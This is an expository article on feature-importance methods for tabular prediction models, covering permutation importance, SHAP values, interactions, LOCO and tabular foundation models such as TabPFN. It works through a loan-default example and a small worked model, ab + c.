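# Feature importance scores and internal analysis as explanations of tabular models

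## What does it mean to explain the prediction of a tabular model?

Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a borrower or a patient, and each column holds one fact about every case. A tabular model estimates a missing value in one column from the values in the others. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will repay, and medical researchers use them to predict whether a patient will live another five years. Explaining a prediction means telling a person why the model produced it. People want explanations for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

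Suppose a woman of 29 applies to a bank for a loan of €5,000. Her row in the bank's data also records an income of €2,100 a month, €150 in her current account and one year in her present job. The bank's model estimates a 38% chance that she will default (fail to repay), and the bank turns her down. She, or someone auditing the bank, could ask at least three questions.

Which columns are related to default in the world? People who are new in their jobs may miss more payments, for example. The model may be evidence on this, but the answer doesn't depend on the model.

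An explanation can describe how the model's output depends on the columns, such as whether the output would fall from 0.38 to 0.30 if she had €2,000 in the account. This kind of explanation is only about the model, including its mistakes.

An explanation can describe the steps the model takes to compute a borrower's predicted default probability of 0.38. The model might add a penalty for each weak column, or it might find past borrowers who resemble her and return the share who defaulted.

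These are easy to confuse. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) uses Anscombe's quartet to show why a fitted model is a poor guide to the world. The quartet is four small tables with almost the same averages, correlations and best-fitting straight line. They look very different when plotted. One follows a curve, and in another a single stray point sets the slope. Someone who had only the line could not tell which table it came from.

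*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of model fitted to the same patients to predict cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease. It ranks the columns for each model by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The models had similar accuracy, but TabPFN shared only about seven to ten of its top twenty columns with each of the others. The researchers reasonably call this moderate to high agreement. But since the disease was the same throughout, part of each ranking must reflect the model or noise in the scores.

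Two programs can also produce the same outputs through different steps. For example, one might add two debts and multiply the total by three, while another multiplies each debt by three and then adds the results. No test of their outputs can distinguish them, and the difference doesn't matter if all anyone wants is the outputs. But nobody can test a real model on every possible input, and knowing its steps might reveal what it does on the inputs nobody has tried.

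European law already requires some kind of explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. They suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result, which is the question about outputs.

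### The model as a function

The bank built its model from past loans whose outcome it knows. The columns the model uses as input are its features, and the column it predicts, here default or repayment, is the label. German Credit, a public table of this kind, has 1,000 loans and 20 features, and 30% of the loans ended in default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 prediction methods on 14 tables of loan defaults, including German Credit. In such a comparison, researchers fit each model on some of the rows, the training data, and check its predictions on the remaining rows, the test data, whose labels they withhold from the model.

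After fitting, the model is a mathematical function *f* that always gives the same number for the same row of features. For the applicant's row *x*, *f*(*x*) = 0.38.

A person can understand some models just by reading their parameters. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and with five features a loan officer can read the weights off a card. Leblanc calls a predictor a black box when a person can understand very little of its decision process by considering the predictor alone. Whether a predictor is a black box therefore depends on who is looking, as Leblanc accepts, and not on whether its workings are secret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies the term to all but the very simplest neural networks, even when every parameter is open to inspection, because inspecting the parameters doesn't make the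 operations intelligible.

### Three families of predictor

A decision tree sorts a row through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the current account holds less than €200, and gives the same number to all rows that end in the same place. A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. A random forest averages their outputs, while in gradient boosting each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones leave. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual boosting programs. Because the trees split on thresholds, the output changes in jumps. It may change between €199 and €201 and then stay constant over a wide range. A person can follow a single small tree, but not five hundred at once.

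An ordinary neural network passes the row through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The vectors between input and output are the network's hidden representations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the labels of one particular table, and it starts again for each new table.

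A tabular foundation model is also a neural network, but its developers train it before they have seen the bank's table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they built the second version of TabPFN, the best-known example. They wrote a generator of artificial tables. For each table, it draws a random causal graph, a network of quantities in which some determine others through random functions. It feeds random noise through the graph, picks some of the quantities as features and one as the label, and records the values row by row. The researchers generated around 100 million tables, hid the labels of some rows in each, and trained the network to predict them from the rest of the table. This pretraining took two weeks on eight graphics cards, and the weights don't change afterwards.

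To use the model, the bank supplies its past loans with their outcomes (the context rows) and the new applicant's row without a label (the query row). The network takes in all the rows and returns a probability in a single pass. Predicting from labelled examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

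There is a theory of what the network approximates. Let *D* be the context rows, *x\** the query row, *y\** its unknown label, and φ one possible mechanism that could have generated the table. The ideal prediction is then

$$p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, D) = \int p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi .$$

The integral averages the predictions that each mechanism would give, with more weight on mechanisms that are more plausible given the context rows. Nobody can calculate it for a realistic range of mechanisms, so the network learns to approximate it. As Baesens and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only tables that resemble the artificial ones, which matters for lending because real borrowers' data may not.

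The important difference for explanation is where a model stores what it has learned about loans. A tree ensemble stores it in its thresholds, and an ordinary network stores it in its weights. TabPFN uses the same weights for loans as for tumours, so whatever it infers about this bank's borrowers exists only in the hidden representations it computes from the context rows. Its output is a function *f*(*x*, *D*) of the applicant's row *x* and the context rows *D*, so the applicant's 0.38 could change if the bank swapped some old loans in the context for others, even if her own row stayed the same.

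### How the families compare in 2026

Boosted trees were the default choice for tables for about two decades. When *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark, appeared in 2025, its maintainers found that boosted trees were still strong contenders and that foundation models excelled mainly on smaller tables. This changed quickly, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that foundation models ranked ahead of tuned tree ensembles on the TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026. The paper is by the research team of the company Neuralk-AI and covers the company's own product, though others run the leaderboard.

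TabPFN-3 predicts loan defaults slightly better than tuned tree ensembles. Baesens and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5. Over the 14 tables, TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 without any tuning, and CatBoost, the best of the tuned tree ensembles, averaged 0.750. In a separate experiment on nine larger tables, they reduced the amount of data to test how well the models perform with fewer loans. TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 against CatBoost's 0.677 with 750 loans, and 0.763 against 0.754 with 30,000.

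The broadest test is *BeyondArena*, from *Beyond IID* (2026) by Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues. Its 142 tables include awkward ones that earlier benchmarks left out. Foundation models won clearly on half of the tables, at least matched the best rival on another fifth, and lost clearly on 42. They tended to do worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tables whose test rows came from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital or country. Four of the researchers are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, which makes the losses more believable than the wins. A newer version of TabPFN has since narrowed the gap. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the Prior Labs team claims first place overall on the same benchmark, but tuned neural networks still score highest on large tables, on tables with new groups, and on tables whose test rows come from a later time than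 the training rows.

Other results are less favourable. Shaktah and colleagues, who were not promoting a model of their own, found that TabPFN-2.5 beat the best conventional model on only 2 of 12 clinical tasks, though most differences were within 0.02 AUC. Their design slightly favours the conventional models, because it compares TabPFN-2.5 with the best of twelve, chosen separately for each task. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted wins on 1,815 tables and found nearly a three-way tie, with 34.5% for TabPFN, 33.9% for ordinary neural networks and 31.6% for boosted trees. They used the 2025 version of TabPFN and left all models untuned, so the tie is better evidence about last year's models than about this year's.

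A bank with tens of thousands of past loans would therefore probably get its best accuracy from a foundation model, but it might well give up the extra accuracy for a faster or more familiar model. Both kinds of model will be used to make decisions about people for some time, and both need explaining.

### Explaining from outside and from inside

A post hoc explanation is one that somebody produces after training, by a procedure separate from the model itself. For tables it usually takes the form of a score for each feature. SHAP values are one such score, and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does when one column is scrambled, is another. The procedure feeds rows to the model, alters them, and records what comes out. It needs some data and the model's outputs, and nothing else, so it works on any of the three families. (Some fast methods for trees do read the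 thresholds, but only to get at the same quantities sooner.)

Internal analysis, or mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's hidden representations and components to find out how it computes. It also happens after training, but the investigator must be able to read the values in the hidden layers and ideally change them. This rules out some commercial models. Neuralk-AI publishes the weights of two of its Seldon models but offers the third, Seldon+, only as an online service and does not disclose its configuration. An outsider can therefore calculate feature scores for Seldon+ but cannot analyse its layers.

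Davies and Khakzar compare feature scores and internal analysis to two periods in psychology. Behaviourists studied stimulus and response without considering the mind, while the cognitive psychologists who followed them studied mental representations and processing. The comparison makes internal analysis look somewhat better, because cognitive psychology prevailed, but Davies and Khakzar regard the approaches as complementary. In the loan example, feature scores describe how the output depends on the columns and internal analysis describes the steps that produce it, but neither directly establishes what makes real borrowers default.

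Internal analysis of tabular models is recent. In 2025, *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* showed that the model's hidden representations separate the classes of a table well enough to serve as inputs for another predictor. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six foundation models layer by layer. Their stated aims are to detect limitations and failures and to make behaviour more predictable in untested settings.

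### What a good explanation should let someone do

Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Leblanc takes up an argument that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. It is therefore better to ask what an explanation lets a person do that they could not do before than to ask whether it is complete. Three abilities seem worth testing.

An explanation should let a person predict how the model will behave on changed inputs. If the bank tells the applicant that her low balance counted against her, she should be able to judge roughly how another €1,000 in the account would change the 0.38, and the bank can check her estimate by running the model. This is close to what the European judges had in mind.

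One test of an explanation is whether it leads an auditor, without a hint, to a feature the model should not rely on. For example, a bank may fill in a column only after a borrower has missed a payment. This column predicts default very well in past loans but is always empty for new applicants. Baesens and colleagues removed columns prone to this kind of leakage before fitting any models, but a bank may overlook one. Other features are wrong to use for legal or moral reasons, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

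An explanation should also let someone who deploys the model foresee its failures. The Neuralk-AI team built artificial tables that are good tests of this. In one, the label flips back and forth rapidly as a feature increases, and the best possible accuracy is 94.5%. Seldon reaches 91.7%, but TabICLv2, a foundation model that does very well on ordinary benchmarks, gets 50.0%, no better than chance. Other failures are less obvious. In the credit comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than any other model but underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 tables, by 1.42 percentage points on average.

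Checking whether an explanation looks sensible is a much weaker test. Leblanc reproduces an experiment with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, one trained on the correct labels and the other on random ones. For the same image of a zero, maps of the pixels that mattered to each network's prediction looked much alike, even though the network trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits.

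## How are permutation importance and SHAP values calculated?

The arithmetic behind permutation importance and SHAP values is easier to follow on a tiny artificial model than on the bank's. Take three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, that are independent of one another and follow the standard normal distribution, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model is

$$f(a,b,c) = ab + c .$$

Here the effect of *a* depends entirely on *b*. If *b* is 3, raising *a* by 1 adds 3 to the output. If *b* is 0, it adds nothing, and if *b* is negative, the output falls. Real models contain interactions like this. For instance, a low bank balance might count more against a borrower who is new in her job.

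### Permutation importance

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance to find out which variables a forest depends on. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the rows, leaving some unused. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among the unused rows, ran those rows through the tree, and reported the percentage increase in wrong classifications. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16.

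The procedure works for any model. An analyst first measures the model's error on test rows, then shuffles one column across those rows while leaving the other columns and the labels in place, and measures the error again. The importance of the column is the rise. In the bank's table, the applicant would receive some other borrower's account balance but keep her own age, income and job. Let *L* be the measure of error, *Y* the label, *X*<sub>−j</sub> all features except *j*, and X̃<sub>j</sub> a value of feature *j* from an unrelated row. Then

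$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}),\, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),\, Y)\big].$$

The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so analysts usually average over several. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, so a score of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error. This ratio is easier to compare between models, but Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) point out in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* that it is unstable when the original error is close to zero and undefined when it is zero.

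Suppose that *f* = *ab* + *c* is a perfect model, meaning that the label always equals *ab* + *c*, and that *L* is the squared error. Shuffling *c* changes the prediction by the difference between two independent draws, and the average square of that difference is 1 + 1 = 2. Shuffling *a* changes the prediction by such a difference multiplied by *b*. Since *b*² averages 1, the result is again 2, and by symmetry *b* also scores 2. All three features therefore have the same score, 2, as they would in a perfect model *a* + *b* + *c*, which has no interactions.

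*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) cites a general result that explains these numbers. When features are independent, permutation importance is twice the explained variance that a model loses without the feature. Without *a*, the product *ab* is unpredictable, so its whole variance of 1 is lost. The same happens without *b*, so the product's full variance counts toward the importance of both features.

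Bénard and colleagues also found that popular random forest packages calculate three different quantities under the name permutation importance. Some measure the error of each tree separately, and others measure the error of the whole forest. One version shuffles the feature separately for each tree, then averages the trees' predictions. The wrong values then largely cancel out, and in a large forest *c* would score close to 1 instead of 2. Two analysts with the same forest and data could therefore report different importances because they use different software.

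### The Shapley rule

Unlike permutation importance, which describes a whole table and needs true labels, SHAP values describe a single prediction and need no labels. They are based on a game theory problem: how to divide a team's earnings fairly among players who contributed unequally and depended on one another. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. Several researchers applied it to prediction models before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) put the earlier methods into one framework and named it SHAP. The players are the features, and the money is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

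The rule needs to know what each possible team would earn alone. This is the job of the value function *v*(*S*), which gives the prediction that the model is taken to make when only the features in the set *S* are known. The marginal value function keeps the known features at their values in the row under explanation, fills in the others from a collection of background rows, and averages the outputs:

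$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

The symbol *S̄* stands for the features outside *S*. To find the value of the applicant's balance alone, the bank would combine her €150 with the age, income, job and loan of a past borrower, run the model, repeat this with many other borrowers, and average the outputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional value function, which fills in the missing features from rows that resemble hers, and use the marginal one as an approximation. The two are equal when the features are independent, as in *ab* + *c*.

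Now let the features become known one at a time, in a random order. Each feature changes *v* by some amount when its turn comes, and its SHAP value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With *M* features, this is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

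Take the row *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 1, where the prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The average prediction is 0. The value function comes out as follows:

| Known features | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Knowing only that *a* is 2 doesn't change the average prediction, because 2*b* averages zero over all values of *b*. So *a* adds 0 if it comes before *b* and 6 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the SHAP value of *a* is 3. The SHAP value of *b* is also 3, by the same reasoning, and that of *c* is 1 because *c* adds 1 in every order.

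*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four axioms that this rule satisfies. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole gap, here 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that always make the same contribution, as *a* and *b* do in this row. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never changes *v*. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its SHAP values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. His proof takes *v* as given, so it gives no reason to prefer one value function to another.

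SHAP values also don't determine how the model will behave when an input changes. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For the model 1.5*a* + *b* + *c* in the same row, that gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 1 for *c*. The prediction is also 7, so the explanation is identical to the one for *ab* + *c*. But if *a* rises from 2 to 3, the prediction of *ab* + *c* rises to 10 and that of the linear model only to 8.5. Someone given the three SHAP values, the prediction and the average could not tell which increase to expect, because the 3 for *a* could be half of the product *ab* or the effect of *a* alone.

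### Making SHAP values affordable

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so three features have eight, the applicant's five have 32, and the 20 in German Credit have 1,048,576. With 100 background rows, the bank would need more than 100 million predictions to calculate one borrower's SHAP values exactly. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), exact calculation for general models, including neural networks, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that nobody expects to solve quickly. For most models, people therefore estimate SHAP values from a sample.

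The simplest way is to sample orders. The analyst picks a random order and a random background row, switches the features of that row one by one to the applicant's values, and writes down how much the output changes at each switch. Averaged over many orders and rows, the changes approach the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts *v*(*S*) from a list of ones and zeros marking which features are in *S*. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the SHAP values if the regression includes every subset and gives each one the weight

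$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)} .$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the values to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two sets. Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP reaches similar accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling feature orders does.

The regression also shows what SHAP values leave out. In the *ab* + *c* example, it gives *a*, *b* and *c* values of 3, 3 and 1, so it predicts 3 when only *a* is known, but the true value is 0. More sampling can't remove this error, because *v* is not additive and the SHAP values are only its best additive summary under these weights.

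Newer methods mostly try to choose the subsets better. A common technique is to evaluate each sampled subset together with its complement. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends a sampling scheme that has a mathematical guarantee on the error. For Kernel SHAP, this scheme amounts to picking the subset size uniformly at random. *PolySHAP* also adds products of features to the regression, so that interactions disturb the estimates less. *ShapleyOG* (2026) points out that the usual schemes are fixed before anyone has seen an output and distinguish subsets at most by size, so they can't concentrate on the features that turn out to matter.

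SHAP values for tree ensembles can be calculated without sampling. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the trees' split thresholds. Its example is a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of patients have both symptoms, so the average prediction is 20. If only the fever is known for a patient with both, the algorithm follows the patient's own branch at the split on fever. At the split on cough, it follows both branches, weights each by the share of training rows that went that way, and gets 40. The same calculation with only the cough known gives 40, so each symptom has a SHAP value of 30.

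Doing this separately for every subset would take as long as before. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size would go down each branch. For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, this reduces the running time from the order of *TL*2<sup>*M*</sup> to the order of *TLD*². By linearity, the values for the ensemble are the sums of the values for the separate trees. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

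Their example also shows why they wanted to replace an older method, which credits each feature with the change in the average at its split. For the patient with both symptoms, this gives fever 20 and cough 40, only because the tree splits on fever first. They built a second tree that adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. The model now depends more on cough, but the old method cuts the credit for cough from 40 to 25, while the SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. A similar defect affects "gain", a widely used importance score that adds up the improvement from all splits on a feature.

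Software for tree models offers two versions of SHAP values, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls path-dependent and background. The path-dependent version uses the counts of training rows stored in the tree, as above. The background version calculates the marginal value function directly from an explicit set of background rows, which takes longer. The two can differ when features are correlated. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the standard SHAP package in Python limits the background version to 100 rows, so a bank with 30,000 past loans would compare its applicant with at most 100 of them.

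### From single predictions to a ranking

A bank may also want to know which features matter most overall. The usual method is to calculate SHAP values for many rows and average their absolute values, because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Averaging still discards information, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends keeping the individual values and plotting them together. The plot shows how the whole model behaves, and each point remains correct for its own row.

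For *ab* + *c*, the SHAP values of *a* and *b* are both *ab*/2 in every row, and the SHAP value of *c* is *c*. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and that of the product of two independent ones is 2/π, or about 0.64. The mean absolute SHAP values of *a*, *b* and *c* are therefore about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.80.

| | *ab* + *c*: *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* + *b* + *c*: *a*, *b*, *c* |
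|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.32, 0.32, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

Permutation importance ranks the three features of *ab* + *c* equally, while SHAP values rank *c* far above the others. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the product *ab*. Permutation importance counts all of it toward *a* and all of it again toward *b*, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. That alone would lower the scores of *a* and *b* to 0.40. The rest of the difference arises because the SHAP scores average absolute values instead of squares. The product *ab* has the same variance as *c* but is more often close to zero and occasionally very large, and squaring gives those rare large values more weight. Correlation and estimation error play no part, because the features are independent and both results are exact.

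The two scores differ in more than whether they measure errors or outputs. Casalicchio and colleagues call a score of outputs a feature effect and reserve the term feature importance for scores of performance. But they also propose a hybrid, which uses the Shapley rule to divide the rise in error when all features are shuffled. For *ab* + *c* under squared error, this hybrid gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 1, 1 and 2, so it still puts *c* first even though it measures errors, as permutation importance does.

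Which ranking is better depends on what it is for. If the bank is worried that a data supplier might deliver a scrambled column, permutation importance is the right measure, because scrambling *a* would do as much damage as scrambling *c*. Mean absolute SHAP values are better for describing how much credit each feature receives in a typical prediction. They can mislead someone choosing features to drop, because a feature can rank low merely by sharing its effect with another.

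### Telling a product from a sum

Permutation importance doesn't distinguish *ab* + *c* from *a* + *b* + *c*, and the SHAP values of a single row don't distinguish *ab* + *c* from 1.5*a* + *b* + *c*. But a different calculation on the same outputs is enough to tell whether the model multiplies or adds, so there is no need to look inside it.

Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values for this purpose. For two features *i* and *j* and a set *S* of others, they first work out how much more the two add together than they add separately:

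$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

They then average this over the sets *S*, with weights like those of the Shapley rule, and give each feature half of the result. For *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the calculation for *a* and *b* is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 if *c* is unknown and 7 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6 if it is known, so the interaction is 6, or 3 for each feature. Subtracting a feature's interactions from its SHAP value leaves its main effect, which is 0 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 1 for *c*. For 1.5*a* + *b* + *c*, the interaction is 0 and the main effects are 3, 3 and 1. The interactions and main effects therefore distinguish the two models, which have the same SHAP values.

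Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) does something similar for the whole model. It splits *f* into a constant, a function of each single feature, a function of each pair, and so on, so that no part repeats what a simpler part already contains. For *ab* + *c*, the parts are *ab* and *c*, each with a variance of 1. For *a* + *b* + *c*, there are three single-feature parts and no pairs. Half of a feature's permutation importance is the total variance of the parts that contain it. In *ab* + *c*, these halves add up to 3, though the variance of the output is only 2. Comparing the two totals therefore shows that some features interact, but not which ones.

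These methods describe only the outputs. Internal analysis is needed to tell whether a neural network with these outputs has the product *ab* anywhere in its hidden layers.

The difficulty is the number of possible interactions. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Pairwise interactions and main effects also can't always distinguish two models. In the row (2, 3, 1), the model *abc* has an interaction of 3 for every pair and a main effect of −1 for every feature. The model 0.5*ab* + 1.5*ac* + *bc* − 0.5*a* − *b*/3 − *c* has the same values but contains no three-way product. An analyst would have to calculate three-way interactions to tell them apart. Calculating interactions of every order for the 20 features of German Credit takes more than a million terms.

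For trees, the pairwise values take about *M* times as long to calculate as ordinary SHAP values. If the time grew exactly in proportion, the prediction that took 0.08 seconds to explain would take about 8 seconds. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to interactions of any order in a single pass through the tree. For other models, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a tree ensemble to imitate the model and calculates the ensemble's interactions exactly. This is fast, but its accuracy depends on how closely the ensemble matches the original model. Even so, 4,950 numbers about each borrower are too many to read, so an analyst would have to select the largest few or already have an idea of where to look.

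### Leaving a feature out

LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", measures importance by fitting the model again without the feature. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) credits it to work by Lei and others in 2018. If *f*<sub>−j</sub> is the refitted model, then

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{-j}(X_{-j}),\, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),\, Y)\big].$$

With squared error and perfect fitting, all three features of *ab* + *c* have a LOCO score of 1. Without *a*, the best remaining prediction is *c*, and the error is the variance of *ab*. The scores are half the permutation importances because the refitted model predicts as well as possible without the feature, while shuffling gives the original model a wrong value. The features of *a* + *b* + *c* also score 1 each, so LOCO doesn't distinguish the product from the sum either. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026)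 rate the computation needed as low for permutation importance and high for LOCO, because LOCO requires fitting a new model for every feature. For a boosted ensemble with 100 features, that means training 100 more ensembles.

Tabular foundation models learn in context, so they don't need to be retrained when a feature is removed. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) use this to make LOCO practical for TabPFN in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*. They delete the feature's column from the context and query rows, then run the network again.

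Prediction, on the other hand, is expensive, because every pass has to process the context rows again. In the first version of TabPFN, which Rundel and colleagues used, every context row is compared with every other, and every query row with every context row. The number of comparisons for *n* context rows and *q* query rows is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + nq .$$

With 700 context rows and 300 query rows, that makes 454,650. A pass with one query row would still need 245,350. Methods that repeatedly call the model with a few altered rows therefore waste most of their computation, and Rundel and colleagues recommend putting as many altered rows as possible into one pass.

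Molnar (2026), in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, timed the methods on a laptop with a table of this size and TabICL, another tabular foundation model. Permutation importance took 104 seconds. The software shuffled each of five features five times and ran the model once on the intact table, so it needed 26 times as many predictions as ordinary use. Molnar then timed permutation importance and LOCO on a single feature, averaging over 100 repetitions. LOCO took about as long as permutation importance with TabICL and ten times as long with a random forest, although the forest was still much faster overall. For a whole table, LOCO might even be faster than permutation importance on a foundation model, because deleting a column isn't random and doesn't have to be repeated, so five features would need six passes instead of 26.

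Slow prediction hampers the calculation of SHAP values most. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applied Kernel SHAP to a small foundation model on 14 tables, with 150 background rows. Explaining 50 rows took 610 seconds on average, and more than an hour on the slowest table. The study had already left out tables with many features because the calculation would have taken too long.

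Refitting with little compute is one way around this. Rundel and colleagues delete the columns of unknown features and let TabPFN predict from the rest, instead of filling them in from many background rows. They tested both approaches on three tables with six features each. For the same amount of computing, refitting almost always came closer to the correct SHAP values, although filling in did better on one table when very little compute was allowed. However, the comparison favours refitting because Rundel and colleagues define the correct values by refitting. Filling in describes how one fixed model responds to altered rows, whereas refitting compares what the network predicts from different sets of columns, so with refitting the bank would be explaining a collection of models and using only one of them. Olsen and Christensen use refitting to explain other models. They have TabPFN learn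 to predict another model's output from each subset of features, which provides an estimate of the conditional value function.

Sena and Azevedo address this by building the explanation into the network. Their model, ShapPFN, outputs a baseline and one contribution per feature, and adds these up to make its prediction. During pretraining, a penalty pushes the contributions towards the SHAP values for the marginal value function. ShapPFN explains 50 rows in 0.06 seconds, and its contributions agree closely with those from Kernel SHAP (*R*² = 0.96, against 0.18 without the penalty). It predicts as well as a similar small model without the built-in explanations, with an average AUC of 0.848, but the second version of TabPFN reached 0.872 on the same tables. The contributions explain only ShapPFN's predictions, so a bank that uses TabPFN would have to switch to a less accurate model to get them.

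## What do the scores measure when features are correlated?

The three features of *ab* + *c* were independent, which is rare in real tables. In the bank's data, older borrowers have usually been in their jobs longer, and people with high incomes tend to keep more in their accounts. When features are correlated, the scores can conflict even for the simplest model, and some of them depend on predictions for people who can't exist.

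### Rows that never occur

Suppose the bank shuffles the column for years in the present job. The 29-year-old applicant might receive the 35 years of a 60-year-old borrower. The model still returns a probability for this row, but it has never been fitted to anything similar. Predicting at combinations of features that the training data hardly contain is called extrapolation, and a model that is accurate on ordinary test rows may still extrapolate badly. Marginal SHAP values have the same problem, because they combine some features of one row with the remaining features of another. In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that permuting pregnancy status in a medical table would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

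To see how much this matters, they generated tables from a known rule with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon .$$

Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise ε is small. Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression to 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. When the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. Then they set the correlation between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0.9. The forests and networks ranked these two above *x*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>5</sub>, which have the same coefficient as *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and often above *x*<sub>9</sub>, which has a larger one. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

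A linear regression applies the same coefficient to a feature everywhere. Because the true rule is also linear, the model's predictions are right even in regions with no training data. A feature's permutation importance here is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of how the features are correlated.

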